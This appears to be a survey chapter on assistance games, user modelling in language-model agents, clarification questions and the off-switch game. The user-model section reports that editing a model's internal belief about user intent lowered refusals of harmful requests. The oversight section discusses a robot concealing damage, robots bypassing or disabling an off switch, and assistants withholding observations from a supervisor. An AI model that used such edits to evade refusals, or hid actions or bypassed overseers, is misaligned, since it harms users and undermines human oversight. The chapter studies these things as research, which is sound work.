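Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games without requiring such signals in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and then both observe the reward. They compare the total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

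Trying every pair is impractical. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are already 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both players that guarantee

total reward ≥ (1 − 1/e) × best total − shortfall

The fraction 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average per round shrinks as play continues. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person signal a change of policy, the total grows only roughly as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the code reduces the average shortfall per round from 0.1 to 0.01 over 10,000 rounds.

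The algorithms rely on each extra response the assistant has ready adding less value than the one before. They also require the person to change strategy rarely and the assistant to adapt quickly. The researchers proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Some games can still be much easier, as the block example shows.

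The guarantee applies when the person follows the prescribed algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do. It also assumes that the assistant sees the reward after every round, but a kitchen robot may never find out how much somebody liked the soup. Each round is a single exchange, and the researchers leave open how to extend the result to long tasks, such as cooking a meal, in which the person's preference stays the same throughout.

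### AssistanceZero

For long tasks, the best evidence is experimental. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to help build the house without seeing it. The world measures 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types including air. Each correct placement or removal earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible, while earlier work on assistance games had considered fewer than 20 goals.

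The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. An assistant trained with PPO could easily build a known house but hardly helped with an unknown one. Early in training, the assistant places most blocks wrongly and loses points, so it soon learns to build almost nothing. The shared reward also includes points from the human's actions, which makes it harder to tell which of the assistant's actions were useful. Rewarding only the assistant's actions helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

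Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman level at Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. From the history of the game, AssistanceZero's network produces four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a prediction of the goal, given as probabilities of each block type at each location
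- a prediction of the human's next action.

AlphaZero needs only the first two outputs, because the rules of chess specify what each move does and who has won. In the building game, the next state also depends on what the person does, and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint, so the two extra outputs predict the person's actions and the reward.

The search works by imagining possible futures. It picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a human action from the network's prediction, and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals:

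estimated reward = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × P(θ | history)

The search repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not yet explored. It then uses the network's estimate of future reward from that situation to update the value of the actions that led there. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often. During training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the actual rewards, goals and human actions.

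The next table shows results with a simulated partner, on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it used only the network's action probabilities, without searching during the game. The search therefore matters mainly in training, and the advantage over PPO does not come from extra computation during play. A version without memory built nothing useful, presumably because it had to infer the goal from the current state alone.

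### Eight simulated people

To train an assistant that works with real people, the researchers needed a realistic simulated human. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player acting as the assistant in half of the sessions, and compared eight simulated humans.

Two models learned to build by maximising reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned by behaviour cloning from the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three used piKL, which starts from a clone and adds a search for actions that earn more reward. The table shows each model's cross-entropy when predicting the actions of people building alone (lower is better), and how much of a house the model completed alone in ten minutes.

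| Simulated human | Prediction error | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone, solo sessions | 2.11 | 30% |
| Clone, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 40% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 74% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising models built faster than people but predicted them poorly. The clones predicted people well but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The piKL models predicted people almost as well as the clones and built at a similar speed to people.

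The researchers then trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated humans and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL models did best, and those trained with reward-maximising models did worst. An assistant can therefore solve its training game well and still be a poor partner because it trained with an unsuitable model of a human.

### The study with real people

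Laidlaw and colleagues chose the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the last piKL model and tested it with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an AI assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. The order varied between participants, who were not told what kind of assistant they had.

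| Assistant | Average helpfulness, out of 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 | ±0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | ±0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | ±0.5 |

People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall, and when the person removed a single block, it removed the other extra blocks. It did this because it treated the removal as evidence about the blueprint, not because anyone had programmed that response.

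Although the study had only 16 participants, the difference between AssistanceZero and the imitation-trained assistant is clear because their intervals are far apart. But the imitation-trained assistant was a weak competitor. It first learned to predict a simulated human's actions in 10,000 games, but its examples of good assistance came from only the nine assisted sessions. The researchers did not test a full RLHF assistant because they could not easily apply RLHF to the building game. The study therefore shows that assistance games can produce useful assistants for complex tasks, but not that they are better than the methods behind today's language models.

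### Is there a goal to infer?

The blueprint also made the building task an easy case for value alignment, because the person wanted one exact house and could see it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that human values are not like this. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that values such as liberty and equality are often incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them. If so, people have no true utility function for an assistant to estimate. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and can represent doubt only about which one it is. Spizzirri accepts that building in uncertainty still improves on a fixed objective.

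One reply is that θ can be narrower than a complete account of anyone's values. Laidlaw and colleagues let it stand for any information that encodes the shared task. For a coding assistant, θ could be a set of tests that the finished program must pass. If some tests were hidden from the person, the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the person had not noticed.

This reply works well for tasks with a recognisable end. Someone can want a working program without having a utility function that covers their whole life. It works less well for an assistant that helps people choose between a career and a family, because the game still requires a number for every outcome, even when the person has never settled the trade-offs involved. A set of tests can also leave out something that matters, and the assistant would then have no reason to provide it.

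Preferences can change, too. The original game keeps θ fixed, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it vary between rounds, provided the whole sequence is set in advance, so the changes cannot depend on what the assistant does. People may also still be learning what they like. According to the retrospective *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, probably the most important result in the work it reviews is that an assistant helping such a person should model how they learn. Its author also worries that the setting was too simplified to be interesting.

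### When several people want different things

A household robot usually serves more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that try to maximise a combined reward, such as the sum of everyone's rewards. Even when people act honestly, their behaviour may reveal too little for the robot to do this. Suppose two people value three dinners as follows.

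| Dinner | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Salad | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Omelette | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If each person always cooks their favourite dish, the robot sees people make only soup and salad, and never learns that an omelette would be the best compromise.

People also have a reason to mislead the robot. If Ann expects Ben's demonstrations to steer the robot towards salad, she may exaggerate her own dislike of it. Fickinger and colleagues use Allan Gibbard's theorems about voting to show that this problem is hard to avoid when demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does later. If a deterministic method gives each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must either let one person decide the outcome or allow only two outcomes. The researchers also wrote a program that found demonstrations that mislead a standard inverse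 reinforcement learning method on a small grid.

People have less incentive to lie about their preferences when the demonstrations matter more to them. If Ann has to eat what she cooks while the robot watches, she gives up a meal she likes each time she pretends to dislike salad. The researchers prove that honesty becomes the better policy if the demonstration phase is long enough and people clearly prefer their favourite to the alternatives. The designer still has to decide how to weigh Ann's reward against Ben's.

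### When the model of the person is wrong

In the blender example, the robot's caution depends on how reliable it assumes the person is. A reach for the pot is weaker evidence of soup when the person is less reliable. After two reaches, the probability of soup is 0.88 if β is 0.5 and 0.98 if β is 1. If β is 0.5 but the robot assumes it is 1, its estimate passes the threshold of 0.95 and it blends the vegetables at once. This saves 2 minutes on average, whereas waiting would have saved 3.5. The robot blends too early even though it follows the optimal policy for its model.

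*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats both the person's reward and their biases as hidden parameters. The assistant gives advice while uncertain about both, and uses a model of the person to predict how they will respond. This protects it against a wrong guess about how biased someone is, but not against a kind of bias that the model leaves out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing the theory's best pair of policies assumes designers can program both players, which is impossible when one is human. AssistanceZero avoids this assumption by training with a simulated partner based on recordings of people.

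### Keeping the person's options open

An assistant might avoid some of these problems by not inferring a goal at all. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions influence what happens later. The measure is

I(a_H; s⁺ | s)

the mutual information between the person's action a_H and a future state s⁺, given the current state s. Suppose the person is equally likely to try the fridge or the cupboard. If the robot is blocking the cupboard and they end up at the fridge either way, their choice has no influence and the measure is 0 bits. If the robot moves aside, their choice decides where they end up, and the measure is 1 bit. The robot can see that moving helps without knowing what the person wants to cook.

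To estimate this measure in larger settings, the researchers train networks to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's action. The more the action improves the prediction, the more reward the assistant earns. In Overcooked, with a model trained to imitate human players as the partner, the method earned these average rewards.

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
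|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The assistant that inferred rewards did no better than random actions in Coordination Ring and much worse in Cramped Room, so beating it is not strong evidence against goal inference in general. The researchers did not test AssistanceZero, which came later, and they did not run tests with real people. Their method also requires the assistant to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

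In one Coordination Ring game, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the person's lead gave the person's action more influence, but filling the second pot would probably have produced soup sooner.

The researchers prove that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward, assuming the person's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. In a real kitchen, though, few people want flour on the floor, so an assistant that keeps that possible is wasting effort.

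People also sometimes want fewer options. The researchers give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which limits where they can go on holiday. An assistant should not discourage them for that reason. The designer must also choose whom to empower, since giving one person more control over a shared kitchen may leave another with less. The researchers warn that people could reverse the method's sign to train an assistant that reduces somebody's control, and use it against political opponents.

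## User models in language-model assistants

A household robot can watch the person it helps, but a language-model assistant has to build its user model mostly from text. For example, a user who asks for a cheap hotel near a hospital gives hints about their budget and their reason for travelling. Like other partner models, a user model can be implicit in the network's internal calculations or explicit, as in a file of notes.

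### Reading an implicit user model

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read and change a language model's implicit model of its user. They treat the language model's answers to multiple-choice questions as its beliefs about the user. For example, after a conversation they ask whether the user's income is probably low, middle or high, and record the probability the model gives each option. They ask each question in several wordings, rotate the order of the options because models can favour particular positions, and average the results. The questions cover 13 attributes, from gender and education to whether the user means harm.

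The next step compresses these beliefs. It uses two copies of the model, neither of which changes during training. The first copy reads the conversation. From one of its layers, the researchers take the hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers that the network computes as it reads, and reduce it to 128 numbers with a matrix A:

v = A × h

The second copy never sees the conversation. It receives only the question about the user, while a second matrix B converts v back to full size and adds it to this copy's own hidden state:

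new h = h + B × v

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match the recorded beliefs. Suppose the first copy read a conversation and gave a probability of 0.8 that the user has a low income. The second copy, which has not read the conversation, might give 0.3. Since v is its only source of information about this user, it can reach 0.8 only if v carries what the first copy inferred. After training, simple classifiers can read the user's inferred attributes from v almost as well as from the full hidden state.

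Earlier researchers often studied user models by telling the language model about the user in an opening line before an ordinary task. Holmov and colleagues trained classifiers on such statements in Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers had an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1 on similar statements, but only 0.43 on beliefs the model had formed in natural conversation. Classifiers trained on v scored 0.67 on natural conversations, although they had the advantage of being trained on that kind of data.

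### Editing what the model believes

To change the model's belief about a user's income, the researchers average v separately over conversations in which the model took the user to have a middle income and those in which it took the user to have a low income. They then add the difference between the two averages to the hidden state through B. In the paper's example, this edit shifts the model's travel recommendations towards cheaper options.

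In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the attribute they targeted. Ordinary steering, which computes the same kind of difference from the full hidden state, flipped 21%, and a random change of the same size flipped 13%. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points in OLMo-3-7B and 13 in Qwen3-8B. The test favors the new method because A and B were trained on the same kind of multiple-choice question. An edit targeting one attribute in Llama also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the other twelve.

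As a more independent test, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests, 98% of which it normally refused. When they edited its representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign, it refused 62% of the same requests. Random edits and edits to its representation of the user's gender had much weaker effects. The model's refusals therefore seem to depend on how it represents the user as well as on the request.

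It is less clear whether the effect comes specifically from the model's belief about the user's intent. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical, so editing one largely edits all four. The edit may also lead the model to represent the request itself as less harmful, and the comparison with gender does not rule this out. Exploiting the effect would require access to the model's internal activations.

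All three models are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, who found that frontier models also change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it.

The method recovers how a model represents the user, which may be inaccurate. Nobody checked these representations against the real people in the conversations, and some may reflect stereotypes. When the researchers decoded the average of all the user vectors, they got a user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, though only "benign" had high confidence. The questions also have no "can't tell" option, so the model can express uncertainty only by spreading its probability across the answers. The method could help auditors look for demographic bias, but it could also help companies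 profile their customers.

### A separate agent that models the user

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the user model explicit by pairing a coding agent with a second agent used only to model the developer. If the developer writes "implement a web scraper", the code may need to use a particular library that they mentioned only in an earlier session. The coding agent can query the modelling agent about the developer and receive suggestions.

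The modelling agent keeps a memory with three levels. The lowest level stores complete records of past sessions. The middle level contains an analysis of each session, covering what the user was trying to do, how they communicated and which coding preferences they showed. The top level combines these analyses into one profile of the user. During a session, the agent always has the profile in view and can search the lower levels for details. When the session ends, it analyses the new record and updates the profile.

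The researchers tested the system on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. They replaced the bug reports with vague requests and had GPT-5 play the users. In one version, GPT-5 followed 15 profiles drawn from real developers' sessions. For each profile, the agents could consult 20 past sessions that GPT-5 had partly rewritten to match the profile. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed when both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

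| Agent | Without past sessions | With past sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 51.9 | 18.1 |
| With the modelling agent | 63.4 | 59.7 |

The coding agent did much worse in the second test, even though it had more information. One likely reason is that the simulated users were less cooperative. A user who preferred short exchanges would answer only one question at a time, and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many. The tests check whether the bug is gone, not whether the code suits the developer's taste, so the modelling agent presumably helped mostly by working out what a vague request meant and how to get answers from the user.

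With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model, the coding agent's success rate fell from 18.7% to 14.4% when it could search past sessions itself. The modelling agent can run on a much cheaper model. With GPT-5 nano, it added about 2 cents to a session that typically cost $1.08, and the two agents together fixed 38 of 100 sampled bugs.

In a separate three-week study, 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. They accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions as they stood and 12.1% after changes. Suggestions did worse when the request was extremely vague. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the developers got more done. It also doesn't show how much the memory contributed. For example, one suggestion the researchers single out as useful was to add tests for a new function, which many developers would accept from an assistant that knew nothing about them.

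### What a question is worth

Even a good user model leaves some things uncertain, and the assistant then has to decide whether to ask. Suppose a user wants a quarterly report, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to their meaning calendar quarters and 0.3 to fiscal quarters. The right report is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the assistant goes ahead with calendar quarters, the expected value is 7. If it asks first, it will produce the right report, worth 10. Asking is therefore better if the time it takes and the interruption reduce the value to the user by less than 3.

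M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write this as a general formula. For a question a, an answer o and an outcome y, with h as the conversation so far,

V(a | h) = E_o[max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

U is the value of the outcome to the user. The first term is the highest U the assistant can expect once it has an answer, averaged over the possible answers, and the second is the highest U it can expect now.

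The value of asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If the wrong report did 20 units of damage, perhaps because it went straight to investors, acting at once would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and the question would be worth 9. Asking is worth less when the assistant is already confident. With a probability of 0.95 for calendar quarters and a harmless mistake, the question is worth only 0.5. Unreliable answers also lower the value. If the user misunderstands the question one time in ten, asking has an expected value of 9, so the question in the original example is worth 2.

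A question can reveal a lot about the user without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would improve the user model but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user needs to arrive could.

### Requests that leave things out

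The formula assumes that the assistant has noticed there is something to ask about. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this with deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out of their questions, they collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers and compared the first and last versions of questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version contained information missing from the first. The added information included a limit on scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

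Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from benchmark questions, and gave the edited questions to three agents. The agents' reports met significantly fewer of the original requirements, especially when scope or terminology was missing. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader could get a well-sourced report on the wrong question. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four conditions, those reports lost more quality than reports in which the agent showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents notice may be the hardest to fill by guessing.

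Computer-use agents, which operate a web browser on someone's behalf, face the same problem with higher stakes, because they can send messages and make bookings. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 browser tasks, first with the original benchmark instructions and then with simulated users. GPT-5.6-terra played 44 characters with set ages, incomes, levels of education and amounts of free time. It rewrote each instruction as the character might have put it and answered the agent's questions in character. The agent saw only this dialogue. The table gives the average share of each task's requirements that the agents met.

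| Who made the request | Task completion, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.689 |
| Experts | 0.504 |
| Practical users with a deadline | 0.445 |
| Young adults | 0.414 |
| Older adults | 0.402 |
| All simulated users | 0.441 |

Every model lost between 28% and 45% of its original score. Unstated requirements explain only part of this drop. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 runs that scored below the same model's run with the original instruction. In 17.1% of them, the agent lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, it worked on what the user had asked for and still got something wrong. Some of those failures are probably chance, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. In a further 11.2%, which were hardly failures, the agent stopped because the user had asked to see a draft or check the details first, and the automatic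 check marked the task as incomplete.

The agents seldom asked questions. They asked 609 across the main experiment, and only 24% of these were about a requirement the user had left out.

Li and colleagues tried two remedies with GPT-6 Astra, and neither recovered the loss. In the first, the agent could read the user's profile. Completion fell by 0.027 on information-finding tasks and rose by 0.028 on action tasks, though the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. In the second, the agent had to ask at least one question before it acted, and completion of the simulated users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. When the original instruction was already complete, forced questions lowered completion of action tasks from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated user answered with constraints that the instruction did not contain. A real person might also add new conditions when asked, but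 the agent would then be right to follow them.

Requests from real users could be harder still. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Zhou and others replaced another benchmark's simulated users with 451 people. The simulated users had been wordier and more polite than the people, and had given more complete information at the start.

### Asking before it is too late

In the report example, the question was worth 3 before the work began. If the assistant has already built most of the tables around calendar quarters, the answer may come too late to save much. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

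value(t) ≤ value(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 60% of them do, the answer is worth at most 1.2.

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect by removing information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplying it at a fixed point while the agent worked. The missing information might be the goal, such as what to deliver, or an input, such as which data to use. The agent could not ask for it, so the experiment tests how much an answer helps at each point, separately from whether the agent can notice that something is missing. The next table gives the proportion of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs.

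| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal helped far more in the first tenth of the task than later, while the smaller benefit of learning an input faded by about halfway. Gulati and colleagues treat this as the general pattern, but in code repair even an answer near the end was much better than none, possibly because programmers' tools make it easier to go back and change earlier work. The paper's abstract also states that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than if they had never asked. In most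 of the results, late answers made no difference or still helped. The one clear exception, an input supplied at 90% on MCP-Atlas, is based on 28 combinations of task and model. A third benchmark, of office work, was so hard for the agents that it showed no reliable effect of timing.

The researchers also let three models from 2025 decide when to ask for missing information, which a simulated user then supplied. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Questions at those points would have come too late to supply a missing goal in a short task. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions (3% compared with 11%), although the two models may differ in other ways.

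### Training agents to ask

Language models learn mainly to answer questions, so several groups have tried rewarding them for asking good ones. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for what it reveals about the user's goal:

reward = average log-probability of the true goal after the answer − the same before the question

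The average is over the words, or parts of words, in a description of the goal. If the model typically gave each of them a probability of 0.2 before the exchange and 0.4 afterwards, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. The simulated user revealed a detail only in response to a specific question. Otherwise, the model could have earned the reward by asking a generic question.

Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask simulated customers questions on behalf of a service agent. In one comparison, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks without these questions and 17.8% with them. Training reduced the number of questions the model asked from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Rewarding questions that another language model judged good lowered the success rate to 13.2%. Overall, the researchers report a 3.7% improvement in the success rate with 0.3 extra steps.

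As the flight example shows, though, information about the user is valuable only if it changes what the agent does. Huang and colleagues therefore measure the effect on the task directly. From the same point in a conversation, and with the same hidden goal, they let the agent continue several times after asking a question and several times without it:

value of the question = average score after asking − average score after carrying on

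An agent that continues without asking may still ask something later, so a question's value excludes information the agent would have obtained anyway. A small separate network learns to predict this value and, at each opportunity, picks the question with the highest prediction, provided it is above zero. The agent learns from the same trials, and a question's value changes as the agent improves, because an agent that can't yet use an answer doesn't benefit from it. When the researchers stopped updating the value predictions while the agent continued to train, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

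With a 4-billion-parameter model and simulated users, this method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the next best method. The researchers also tested using information gain instead of task value to choose which questions to try in training. In airline and telecom tasks, this did slightly worse than using no guidance, but the difference was little more than the usual variation between runs.

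A question is also useful only if the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using incomplete bug reports. A user who reports a bug can usually share an error message, but probably can't explain the order in which the program's internal components run. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions that were new, specific to the report, answerable, and about the kinds of information most closely linked to a successful fix. A separate coding agent then used the answers to work on 250 bugs.

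| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, with the full report | 41.6% | – |

The trained model and GPT-5 differed by only three bugs fixed, so the result is better described as the trained model fixing about as many bugs with fewer questions. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues dropped the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions. GPT-5 again simulated the user, with the full report to answer from. A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer, but a real user may know more or less than the report contains.

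### Do people benefit from the trained questions?

M R and colleagues trained an assistant with simulated users and then tested it with real ones. They started from detailed descriptions of photographs, removed some details, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant asked questions, which a simulated user answered from the original text without volunteering anything, and then wrote its own full description. Its reward was the share of the removed details that it recovered.

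With patient simulated users and the same question limit, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant could ask nothing, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than just guessing better. The assistant was less good at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it tended to ask fewer than there were missing details, and it recovered less.

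In the study with people, 76 participants each saw a series of photographs and tried to get the assistant to reproduce them. They wrote their own requests and could stop answering questions at any time. Each participant used the trained assistant for three photographs and the original version for three.

| Average per picture | Original assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
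| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer. People gave longer answers but still finished sooner, and the final images were closer to the photographs. Another model scored this similarity, with a maximum of 1. Both gains were small, and the study did not establish that users would be more satisfied with the results. The researchers compared the trained assistant only with the same assistant before training.

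The result is nonetheless good evidence that questions learned from simulated users can help real users, at least when people know exactly what they want. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it. Someone who is still deciding what they want from a picture or a report may not have an answer.

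## When the partner is also the overseer

A person who works with an agent often supervises it too. They may approve its actions, rate its answers, correct it or switch it off, and they can only do this well if they know what it has done. Suppose the kitchen robot chips a bowl while the person is out of the room. Its record of the person's beliefs still lists the bowl as intact. The robot can use that record to infer that it should tell the person about the chip, or that the person won't notice if it puts the bowl back with the chipped side to the wall. Both inferences use the same partner model, so a better model alone doesn't make the agent easier to oversee.

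### Why a robot might accept being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot has reason to let a person stop it. The robot can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. As in other assistance games, the robot wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is.

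Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the person's decision reveals whether the action is good, which the robot doesn't know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

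People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, then

value of deferring = 6 × (1 − ε) − 8 × ε = 6 − 14ε

This falls to zero when ε is about 0.43, and above that the robot does better by switching itself off. The next table shows the results when the robot is more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Deferring stops paying when the person errs more than |
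|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% of the time |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |

In the last two rows, a robot that stops deferring goes ahead without asking, and sometimes it should. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

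They also derived a formula for the case where the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is its slope, which measures how strongly their decision responds to the action's value. P(correction) is the probability that they overrule the robot's best guess. If lightning triggered the switch instead of a person, the slope would be zero and only the loss from giving up a probably good action would remain. σ² should match what the robot really knows, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Exaggerating its uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

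The robot's estimate of ε, the person's error rate, comes from its partner model. Suppose the robot is 90% sure its action is right and the person errs 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 7.9 and acting is worth 7. If the robot thinks the person errs 30% of the time, it will value deferring at only 5.7 and act without asking. A robot that underestimates its supervisor may therefore bypass them even when it is trying to serve their interests.

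*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. The game assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from those sources, and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, whereas a real supervisor often has to rely on what the agent shows them.

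### When a well-meaning assistant hides things

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that showing the person everything is not always the best policy for an assistant that shares their goal. They define an action as interfering with observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but told the person more. One signal tells the person more than another if the person could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the situation, for example by blurring it or leaving parts out.

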